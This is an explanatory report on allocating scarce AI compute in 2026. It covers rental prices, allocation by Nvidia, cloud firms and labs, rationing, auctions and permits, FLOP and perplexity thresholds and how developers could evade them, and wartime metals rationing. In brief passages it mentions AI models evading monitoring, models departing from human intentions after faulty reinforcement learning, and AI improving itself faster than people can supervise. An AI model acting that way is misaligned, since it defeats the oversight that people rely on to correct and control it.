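# Allocating scarce AI compute: rationing, auctions and tradable permits

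## What AI compute is and how it is allocated today

AI compute is the computing capacity that developers use to build and run AI systems. Most of it comes from accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. For much of 2026, developers wanted more accelerators than the industry could deliver. The shortage was worst in frontier compute, the chips and chip time needed to train or run the most capable models. Nvidia, the cloud companies that rent out chips, and the managers of AI laboratories mostly decide who gets compute, each by a different rule, though governments have begun to decide some cases. States have also had to allocate metals and food in wartime, radio frequencies, and rights to pollute, and they have used very different methods.

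### Chips, hours and tokens

Providers usually rent out compute by the chip-hour, which is one accelerator for one hour. A thousand accelerators rented for 30 days make 720,000 chip-hours. Engineers measure the work done in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication. Since chips differ, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same capacity. This conversion loses information. According to the hardware figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips performs 1.5 times as many low-precision operations a second as a rack of 72 GB200s, but both racks read from memory at the same speed, so how much more useful the GB300 rack is depends on the job.

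Developers train a model by running huge quantities of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. Training the largest models takes many thousands of closely linked chips. Inference is the use of the finished model, and every request uses compute. The model's output comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The research group Epoch AI splits inference into two stages. In the prefill stage, chips process the user's whole input in parallel, and their speed is limited by arithmetic. In the decoding stage, they produce the answer one token at a time, rereading the model's weights and the stored context for each token, so their speed is limited by memory. Operators serve many users together so that each reading of the weights is shared among them, but long inputs reduce this benefit. A GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open model, gains from extra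 simultaneous users up to about 870 when each sends 8,000 tokens, but only up to about 130 when each sends 25,000. AI agents carry long records of their work from step to step, so they use far more chip time per token than an ordinary chat.

Supply cannot follow demand quickly, because a working accelerator needs a processor from an advanced fabrication line, high-bandwidth memory, packaging that joins the two, and a data centre with power and networking, all of which are scarce. Usable compute grows only as fast as whichever of these is in shortest supply, according to a Stanford course page. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates most advanced AI chips, announced in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion that year, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google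 DeepMind, spoke earlier in 2026 of "a few suppliers of a few key components". The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* reports that observers most often cite memory from Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix as the bottleneck.

A shortage in one part of the supply chain can also reduce supply in another. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that when memory prices jumped in early 2026, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators postponed or abandoned new clusters.

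### The shortage of 2026

Epoch AI estimated that if all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips had run Kimi K2.6 at the end of 2025, they could have produced 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests, 6 billion for medium ones and 500 million for very long ones. It estimated potential demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta. Capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold.

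Those ranges overlap, so the estimate does not establish a general shortage in late 2025. It suggests a shortage for long agent tasks, with shortages for other uses to follow. At the stated growth rates, the ratio of demand to capacity nearly triples each year, so even a fivefold surplus (20 billion against 4 billion) would be gone in about eighteen months. The capacity figure is too low because it omits the older and non-Nvidia chips that made up roughly 60% of world supply, but it also reserves nothing for training, which inflates it. Epoch AI also cautions that nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind current demand are, which matters because smaller models would need much less compute.

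Rental prices are firmer evidence. SemiAnalysis surveys more than a hundred buyers and sellers each month, and its price for an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. Most observers had expected the rent for this older chip to fall as Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, arrived. By March customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Tunguz, an investor who follows the Ornn index of rental prices, recorded an even sharper rise for the B200, a Blackwell chip.

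The first clear easing came in late November. Parekh (2026) reported in his newsletter, *AI*, that SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic, Google and others, had cut its price for small Blackwell clusters by 20% to 35%. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had also declined to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, below the market rate of $6.53.

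| Rental | Earlier price per chip-hour | Later price per chip-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | SemiAnalysis |
| B200, Ornn index | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $4.95 (late April 2026) | Tunguz |
| Small Blackwell clusters from SpaceX | $15–15.50 (before the November cut) | $10–12 (after it) | Parekh |

The rows cover different chips and contract lengths, so they do not form a single series. Other evidence is consistent with the last row. SemiAnalysis' contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said some start-ups were quietly looking for tenants for their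 servers.

The shortage is uneven, and it may pass. Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, said that rents were falling for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has chips to rent out and so benefits from high prices, though he was also trying to rent GB300s for his own company's inference. In Parekh's figures, B200 rents were still 48% above their late-August level even after falling in the autumn. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

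Buyers have been paying the most for compute they can use immediately. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million per megawatt a year, compared with $9.7 million to $18.7 million for five-year contracts. Some of that gap may exist only because the contracts date from different times. But an allocation scheme that takes a year to set up could easily start after the shortage it was meant to address has ended.

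### Who decides now

Allocation starts with Nvidia, which decides whose chip orders to fill. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an April 2026 interview that the company fills orders first come, first served and does not sell to the highest bidder, according to Liang in *Nvidia says GPU allocation follows first-come, first-served principle, not highest bidder*. This is Nvidia's own account. Such a queue favours buyers who can raise money early, since they can order early.

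Cloud companies allocate compute mainly by contract, and SemiAnalysis divides their market by length of commitment. AI laboratories dominate the deals of four to five years, which often cover 50 or 100 megawatts, or roughly 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s. Smaller laboratories and AI start-ups mostly rent for one to three years. The remaining capacity is rented on demand at prices that providers set and seldom change, so in a shortage the chips run out before the price changes. For most of 2026, 华尔街见闻 reported, laboratories and large cloud companies with easier access to finance reserved nearly all new capacity for as long as five years, and little was traded on shorter terms. Start-ups were asked for multi-year commitments, prepayments of up to 30% and sometimes a guarantor, according to 量子位's *硅谷AI现状*. Compute is also traded on exchanges and through futures, but most of the volume is sold through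 bilateral contracts.

Inside AI laboratories, managers decide which projects get compute. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, *The Wall Street Journal*, 9 October 2026) describes the best-known case. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI. 量子位 reported that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, sometimes steps in to move compute to projects he thinks are important. The Next Web found that Google sells outsiders so much time on its accelerators that its own researchers queue for the rest.

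The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, has tried three ways of allocating its GPUs. About 150 researchers share thousands of them, and at any moment they request two to three times as many as the institute has. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* explains that the old system ranked jobs by priority, and that eventually every scheduled job was labelled HIGH. Some researchers "squatted" on GPUs, running empty jobs to keep a machine available for later. The institute then gave important projects exclusive use of certain chips, which stood idle between experiments. Now its leaders divide GPU time among projects in advance, and the scheduler orders incoming jobs by those budgets. Ai2 reports that people now argue about the budgets instead of individual jobs. The change is recent, and the account comes from the team that built the system.

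Laboratories make the last allocation, among their customers, by limiting usage. In spring 2026 Anthropic began metering use at peak hours, and OpenAI dropped its Sora video app partly to free compute for coding and business products, according to a report that Low (2026) reproduced.

The companies that control chips along this chain often do not own them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the compute that each laboratory uses, because some laboratories mainly rent. A rule that applied only to chip owners would therefore miss some of the largest users. Epoch AI also judges that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a rule for frontier laboratories alone would leave most chips uncovered.

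### Two kinds of scarcity and three problems

The shortages described so far are physical, caused by too few chips or too little power to run them. A government can also create scarcity by limiting how much compute anyone may use, or who may use it, for reasons of safety or security. The difference matters when designing an allocation system because high prices have different effects in each case. In a physical shortage, a high price encourages firms to build new factories and data centres, and an authority that holds the price down weakens that incentive. Under a government limit, a high price can't increase the amount of compute permitted. It only enriches whoever holds the right to use compute, and the scarcity lasts until the government relaxes the limit.

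The two kinds interact. A US export rule of November 2026 restricted what data centres could rent to some foreign customers, and about 300 megawatts of capacity needed new tenants, according to figures in 华尔街见闻. Compute became scarcer for the customers who lost access and less scarce for everyone else.

Dividing compute among laboratories, among researchers and among countries poses three separate problems. Laboratories are few, rich and in direct competition. Each knows far better than any regulator what another thousand chips would be worth to it, and may also gain by keeping those chips from a rival. Researchers are numerous and mostly poor, so their ability to pay is a poor measure of the merit of their work. Public research computers exist largely to serve them. Countries answer to no common authority. The states that control chip production can grant or refuse export licences, and the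 others can bargain, build their own supply or smuggle chips.

### Rationing, auctions and tradable permits

Under administrative rationing, an authority allocates a good by decision or rule, regardless of who would pay most. It may give each user an allotment, which is a stated quantity for a period. It may give some orders a priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill them before others. Or it may give each user a budget of points to spend across a group of scarce goods. Nvidia's queue and Ai2's time budgets are private forms of rationing.

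An auction gives the goods to the highest bidders under published rules. In the simplest form, each bidder states how many units it wants at each price, and the auctioneer finds the clearing price, at which the quantity demanded equals the quantity available. Bidders reveal something about what compute is worth to them, and the seller collects the money. The auctioneer can reserve a share for a class of users or limit how much one bidder may win.

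A tradable permit gives its holder the right to use one unit of compute or to sell that right. An authority sets a cap on the total units that may be used in a period and issues permits up to that cap. A laboratory that receives permits for 100 units but needs only 80 can sell the other 20 to a laboratory that needs more. The authority can give the permits away or auction them, and that choice determines who gains the wealth, while later trade largely determines who uses the compute.

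### What happens when the price is too low

Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 accelerators to rent out for a month, and its customers want 2,000 − 200*P* of them at a price of *P* dollars an hour each. At $6, customers want 800, and 200 accelerators stand idle. At $5, they want 1,000, so $5 is the clearing price. If the company or a regulator holds the price at $3, customers want 1,400, and requests for 400 accelerators must go unfilled.

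If a chip rents for $3 an hour but would fetch $5, the customer who gets it gains $2 an hour. The seller has to choose among customers by something other than price, and they will compete on whatever basis it uses. If the seller goes by order date, customers order early, order more than they need and hold on to what they get. If it uses its own judgement, it can favour friends, large accounts or firms in which it has invested.

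If the company holds a lottery instead, each request succeeds with a probability of 1,000/1,400, about 71%. About 286 chips then go to customers who value them at between $3 and $5 an hour, $4 on average, while 286 requests worth $7.50 on average fail. This loses $3.50 of value an hour on each of those chips, about $1,000 an hour in all, or $720,000 over the month. That sum measures only what customers would pay, so a university group with a small budget adds little to it, even if its experiment is important. This is one reason to ration.

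Resale corrects this misallocation, as the 286 low-value winners sublet at $5 to losers who would pay more, together making about $410,000 over the month. The chips end up with the same users as they would at the clearing price, but part of the money goes to lucky applicants instead of the chips' supplier. SemiAnalysis heard of renters dividing up and subletting their clusters at the height of the shortage in early 2026. Once people expect such profits, those with no use for a chip also apply, which lowers everyone's odds of winning one.

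A ban on resale stops the profiteering but leaves the 286 chips where they are. Laboratories often charge their own researchers nothing for compute, and at a price of zero the customers in this example would want 2,000 chips, twice the supply. Ai2's researchers asked for two to three times as much compute as existed and couldn't count on getting a machine when they needed one, so they held on to the GPUs they had by running empty jobs on them.

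## Choosing the unit and setting the total

An authority has to choose what to count and how much to allow before it can ration, auction or issue permits for compute. A scheme that counted GPUs in use, for example, would have treated Ai2's empty jobs the same as its real experiments.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large clusters are hard to hide, suppliers can withhold physical chips, a few companies dominate the supply chain, and computing power is easy to measure. The last reason is weaker than the others, because each of the obvious units leaves out something an authority would want to know.

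### Chips, chip-hours and megawatts

An authority can count the chips each firm owns from sales records and inspections, then convert them into H100-equivalents. The count does not show whether the chips are busy or how well they are linked, and it misses laboratories that mainly rent. Firms can game a simple count by replacing old chips with faster ones, and they can also game a conversion that weights chips by arithmetic speed. For example, a company that mostly does decoding, where memory speed matters more, could keep its GB200s instead of moving to GB300s and produce roughly the same output using two-thirds of the allowance.

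Cloud companies already meter chip-hours for billing, and a laboratory's scheduler logs them on its own clusters. Chip-hours are easy to divide and trade, which suits an auction or a budget. But they don't distinguish idle chips from busy ones, or training from inference. A rule that restricts only training hours can lead to disputes over which hours count as training. In reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, much of the computing goes to generating attempts, which is inference. A developer could lawfully report that part as inference and avoid the restriction.

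Officials can read a data centre's power from its grid connection or electricity meter without inspecting its chips. A GB300 needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so officials can also roughly estimate how many chips the site could run. They cannot tell from the meter whether the site is running AI or ordinary cloud computing. A firm can get more computing from the same megawatts by installing more efficient chips, generate its own electricity if the rule covers only grid supply, or build several sites that each fall below the reporting threshold.

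### FLOP per training run

Lawmakers have mostly chosen FLOP per training run as the unit, and have used it to set thresholds above which a developer must test and report on a model. Engineers can estimate the figure by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed the run achieves. They can also multiply six operations by the number of weights the model uses for each token and the number of training tokens. A model with 500 billion such weights and 30 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer knows these numbers before training starts, so an authority can step in early.

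*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, points out that there is no agreed standard for what to include in a count of training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text. The EU's AI Act also counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The choice matters because many methods applied after pretraining improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase, at far lower cost.

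A FLOP threshold also misses small models with dangerous specialised abilities. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations but used 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Suppose the law forbids any run above 10^26 FLOP. A developer could stop at 9 × 10^25, call the result a finished model, and start a "new" run from its weights. Counting all the compute that went into a model, as the EU does, prevents this. But a developer could still train several specialist models under the limit and send each request to the most suitable one.

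Developers can also shift work from training to inference. A model that reasons at length, or produces many answers and picks the best, can match one that used more training compute. Every request then uses more compute, so the method suits a model with few users and valuable tasks. A laboratory's own AI research involves both, and regulators may worry about that use most.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", is another way around the limit. If the teacher used 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the student 2 × 10^25, the student's own training uses only a fifth of a 10^26 FLOP limit. Aguirre (2025), in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, would add the teacher's compute, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. He counts every earlier computation that could have changed the result, traced back to the point where a human significantly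 changed the input. He proposes a training limit of 10^27 FLOP and a separate inference limit of 10^20 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s.

This rule would be hard to apply to a student trained on another company's model, because laboratories keep their training figures secret. It also can't be used for a cap on total compute. If ten students share a teacher, the rule counts the teacher's compute ten times. That makes sense for judging how capable each student might be, but a cap has to count each operation once.

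### Why a fixed limit loosens

A limit of 10^26 FLOP allows more capable models every year, because researchers find ways to get the same results from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. It estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to match a given model by a factor of about six each year.

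| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a 10^26 FLOP run is worth, in today's FLOP | 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| FLOP needed to match today's 10^26 model | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| H100s needed to do so in 30 days | 96,000 | 16,000 | 2,700 |

The last row assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak. The table also assumes that algorithms keep improving at the past rate and that the improvements work equally well at every scale. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites earlier research which found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the 10^26 run would be worth 6.3 × 10^26 operations after two years, less than a fifth of the figure in the table. An authority therefore can't set a dependable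 schedule of cuts in advance, so it has to keep measuring algorithmic progress and be able to revise the limit.

Evidence from one laboratory suggests that the common 10^26 threshold is already too high to catch many leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The largest models may have used more. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification reported in a forum post (backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*). The poster worried that clusters too small to monitor could soon train such models, which would undermine schemes such as Plan A, a proposal that includes an international compute cap.

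Anthropic initially backed a threshold of 10^26 training FLOPs as a starting point in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. With progress at sixfold a year, that tenfold cut offsets only about fifteen months of it. Each further cut also brings in more developers and smaller clusters, which makes enforcement harder.

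Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Laboratories need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and a limit on the size of a single run does not restrict those experiments. A cap on a laboratory's total compute would slow them, but it would also restrict harmless work.

### Limiting capability instead

If algorithms keep changing what a FLOP is worth, an authority could try to limit what models can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a proposal of this kind in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of *N* tokens,

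log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came in position *i*, and the sum runs over all *N* tokens. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

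overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that, on OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

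A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a FLOP limit. When someone finds a more efficient pretraining method, developers reach the limit with less compute but still have to stop there.

Kaplan's first objection is that perplexity misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A tightening perplexity limit would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

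He also thinks the measure is easy to game. According to another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), developers could change their training at almost no cost so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to notice anything so crude, and worry more about changes with a plausible technical purpose.

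Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, meaning progress that nobody has used yet. It could leak to other developers or produce a sudden jump when the limit is relaxed.

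Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among publicly downloadable reasoning models, the capability of models with similar perplexity rose about half as fast as that of the best models overall (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over, especially if a limit made developers put more effort into improving models in other ways.

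Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit as part of a wider set of limits, because slowing one source of progress is better than slowing none. Kaplan would track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the laboratories. His case against using perplexity as the only measure is strong, because OpenAI's own models are counterexamples.

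An authority cannot divide any of these measures among users. Two laboratories cannot split a perplexity of 0.76 the way they can split 1,000 chip-hours, and one cannot sell its unused capability to the other. The authority can use capability limits to decide who may use compute and for what, but the units it hands out, auctions or makes tradable still have to be chips, hours, FLOP or megawatts.

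### Fixing the price or the quantity

When an authority limits compute because of the harm it may do, it can set a cap, or it can charge a fee for each unit and let users decide how much to buy. If it knew exactly what compute was worth to them, the two would have the same result. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) which does better when the authority has to guess. For a good that does harm, his formula becomes

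Δ = σ²(*b* − *d*) / 2*b*²

- Δ is the expected advantage of fixing the price over fixing the quantity, counted as value to users minus harm to others. If it is positive, the fee is better.
- σ² is the variance of the authority's error about what users would pay for one more unit.
- *b* is how much that willingness to pay falls with each unit added.
- *d* is how much the harm from one more unit rises with each unit added.

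Weitzman wrote Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″)/2*C*″². If the "good" is compute that users give up, *C*″ equals *b*, the rate at which the cost of giving up another unit rises, and *B*″ equals −*d*, the rate at which the benefit of giving up another unit changes. The formula is exact when these rates are constant and a good approximation for small errors.

In a variant of the earlier cloud market, chips are plentiful and free to supply, and an authority restricts them only because their use harms others. The authority expects customers to want 2,000 − 200*P* chips and estimates the harm from the thousandth chip at $5 an hour, so it would choose either a cap of 1,000 chips or a fee of $5. Willingness to pay falls by $1 for every 200 additional chips, so *b* is $0.005. If customers are equally likely to value every chip at $1 more or $1 less than expected, σ² is 1. They use 1,000 chips in either case under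 the cap, with the price moving to $6 or $4, but use 1,200 or 800 under the fee.

In the high-demand case, the additional 200 chips are worth $1,100 an hour to customers. If each extra chip does $0.001 more harm than the one before, the 200 chips do $1,020 of harm an hour, and the fee does better by $80. If each does $0.02 more, they do $1,400 of harm, and the fee does worse by $300. The differences are the same in the low-demand case.

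A cap suits a danger that grows quickly past some level of compute, such as AI systems that begin to improve themselves faster than people can supervise. When each chip adds roughly the same amount of harm, such as pollution from the power plants that supply its electricity, a fee is more suitable.

Nobody knows how much compute would be dangerous. If a disaster of a given size is equally likely to start anywhere in a wide range of compute, each chip within that range adds the same expected harm, so *d* is zero and the formula favours a fee. But the fee would have to reflect the cost of the disaster, and estimates of that cost differ enormously.

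The formula also treats errors in estimating value and harm as unrelated. A new algorithm that makes a chip more useful may well make it more dangerous too. If harm rises or falls dollar for dollar with value, the fee in the gentle case goes from $80 better than the cap to $120 worse. This second complication seems more serious than the first, given how fast algorithms are improving.

### Floor and ceiling prices

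An authority that doesn't know how steeply harm rises can combine the two methods. It issues permits for 1,000 chips, offers to sell more at a ceiling price of $5.50, and offers to buy permits back at a floor price of $4.50. Customers then use 1,100 chips in the high-demand case and 900 in the low-demand case.

| Rule | Gentle harm: result compared with a fixed cap, per hour | Steep harm: result compared with a fixed cap, per hour |
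|---|---|---|
| Fee of $5 | $80 better | $300 worse |
| Cap with a $4.50 floor and a $5.50 ceiling | $70 better | $25 worse |

Combining a cap with a price floor and ceiling keeps most of the fee's advantage if harm rises gently and avoids most of the fee's loss if harm rises steeply. The scheme behaves more like a fee as the gap between floor and ceiling narrows, and more like a cap as it widens.

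A price floor protects against issuing too many permits, as the EU did in the early years of its carbon market. An authority that auctions permits can set the floor by refusing to sell below a minimum price. A price ceiling is riskier where safety is the concern, because an authority that will sell any number of extra permits to hold the price down no longer has a cap. It can keep the cap by selling extra permits only from a limited reserve, but the price can rise past the ceiling once the reserve runs out.

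In a physical shortage the authority has no extra chips to sell, so a price ceiling is an ordinary price control and causes queues and hoarding.

### Questions to settle before choosing a method

- Does the harm depend on the total compute in use or on the largest single model? A cap on the total lets a laboratory put its whole share into one run, so concern about the largest model calls for a per-run limit as well.
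- Who has to account for each unit? The owner of a chip, the cloud company that rents it out and the laboratory that uses it may be three different firms in three countries.
- May users save units for later? At sixfold a year, 10^25 FLOP saved for two years would do the work of 3.6 × 10^26 today, so a laboratory could build up a large reserve of future capability while staying within its allowance every year.
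- Who can change the total, how often and on what evidence? The best data on efficiency belong to the laboratories that the total would restrict.
- If the shortage is physical, when does the scheme end? Factories and power companies set the total in that case, and a scheme that outlasts the shortage would ration something that no longer needs rationing.

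## Allotting by priority: the wartime metals record

Between 1940 and 1945, the US government decided which manufacturers got steel, copper and aluminium. That system is the closest precedent for rationing compute among AI laboratories. A few large buyers wanted most of the supply, each was convinced that its own projects came first, and price controls kept them from outbidding one another. The government first ranked orders, then tried to set quantities for each factory, and finally gave each major buyer a quantity of metal to divide among its contractors.

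### Ranking orders

The US government began giving some military orders priority ratings in the summer of 1940. *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history of the war administration (1946), describes the original scale as the letters A, B and C, each with ten grades. By December 1941 the top grades covered weapons, merchant ships and machine tools, according to the War Production Board's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942). Locomotives and fire engines came between A-2 and A-5, and farm machinery and insecticides between A-6 and A-10.

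Manufacturers could pass a rating on to their suppliers, because a high rating on a tank was of little use if the engine maker had to wait for steel. An Army or Navy officer had to countersign and certify that the quantities were no larger than the contract required, but by early 1942 contractors were largely judging that for themselves. Firms without a military rating applied to Washington, which received as many as 130,000 applications a week in June 1942.

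Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, explain how the ratings lost their value. Nobody could blame an official for a late contract if he had rated it A-1, so officials tended to rate everything A-1, and contractors did the same with their subcontracts. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j. Later it added AA and then AAA above them.

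The A grades had become so crowded by November 1941 that A-rated orders took 97.5% of the copper officials were allocating. If that share had continued through 1942, about 44,000 short tons out of 1.75 million would have remained for all other uses. The country had used about 1 million tons in 1940.

New grades did not solve the problem, because the same people handed them out for the same reasons. Ratings also ranked orders without limiting their quantity. Suppose a chip maker can deliver 1,000 accelerators this month and has top-rated orders for 1,500. It can't use the ratings to decide which 500 to leave out. Wartime suppliers in this position had to fill equally rated orders by date of receipt, so rating inflation turned the priority system back into a first-come, first-served queue, much like the one Nvidia says it runs. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same official history,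 notes that the Navy could therefore receive electrical equipment for ships a year from launch while the Army waited for something urgent.

The priority ratings had no expiry date, and officials issued them with little regard to how much metal was available. By 1942 a rating was only a "hunting license", which let its holder look for metal but didn't guarantee any. Ai2 had a similar problem on a smaller scale when its researchers labelled every job HIGH, so the labels no longer showed which jobs should run first.

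Priority ratings can still work when few orders carry them. An authority could keep the top rating scarce by limiting how much metal, or how many chip-hours, each official may assign it to. It would then be setting quantities, which the War Production Board tried next.

### Setting quantities factory by factory

The Board, which took charge of war production in January 1942, turned to the Production Requirements Plan. A few manufacturers had used the plan voluntarily since December 1941, and in June 1942 the Board made it compulsory across the metal industries. *Defensive War* puts the number of plants covered at about 30,000, but *Full Tide of War* gives about 10,000 larger contractors.

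Each manufacturer reported its products and their ratings, its outstanding orders, its stocks, and the materials it expected to need. The Board added up the reports, compared the totals with the expected supply, and told each plant how much of each material it could buy over the next three months. The Board could therefore take existing stocks into account and avoid allotting a plant steel it could not use for lack of copper.

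Opponents of the plan doubted that anyone could run it from Washington. Many manufacturers did not know how much of their metal went into each priority product, and component makers seldom knew where their parts would end up. The shares were based on existing orders, which made it awkward to change the war programme or place new contracts. A firm whose form went missing would have to close, even if it made a vital part for a bombsight. Supporters expected manufacturers to learn the system within a few quarters, and proposed keeping a reserve for emergencies and mistakes.

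The plan exposed large excess stocks but lasted less than a year. Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite an earlier study that attributed this to a shortage of staff, a rushed start and opposition inside the Board. The armed services also fought the plan, which would have replaced the priority system they controlled. It is hard to say whether the plan would have worked with more staff and time.

A deeper problem, which no paperwork could have fixed, was that the government ordered more than factories could make. In the first half of 1942 the military and other purchasing agencies placed more than $100 billion of contracts, which was more than the economy had produced in its best year. In January the programmes for 1942 added up to about $60 billion, when the Board's planners thought about $40 billion was feasible. Factories started far more than they could finish, and production lines stopped because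 other half-finished projects had used the parts they needed. Under pressure from the Board, the services reduced their plans. The Army's supply programme for the year fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, roughly what it achieved. *Full Tide of War* treats these reductions as the first major step towards getting the most out of the factories.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

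The Board announced its next system on 2 November 1942. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board from the military side, assembled it from several competing proposals, including one modelled on Britain's steel allocations. He left most of the detail to the agencies that bought the weapons. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) lists seven of these "claimant agencies": the War and Navy Departments, the Maritime Commission, a unit for aircraft, two agencies for supplies to allies and other foreign needs, and the Office of Civilian Supply. By August 1943 there were fourteen, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, including new ones for housing, farming and petroleum.

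The plan covered only steel, copper and aluminium, and worked as follows.

1. Contractors drew up a bill of materials for each product. It stated how much of each metal the product needed, including scrap, and how long before completion the metal had to arrive. The detail went down to piston rings, of which a six-cylinder engine with two per piston needed twelve.
2. Each claimant agency used these bills to work out its total needs and sent them to the Board.
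3. The Board's Requirements Committee, on which the agencies sat, compared the requests with the expected supply. Its chairman then set an allotment of each metal for each agency.
4. The agency cut its programmes to fit and divided its allotment among its main contractors. Each share carried a number that identified the programme and the month.
5. Contractors kept the metal they needed and passed the rest of the allotment, with its number, to their subcontractors, who did the same.
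6. Whoever finally ordered the metal put the number on the order, and the mill honoured it.
7. The mills reported their shipments to the Board.

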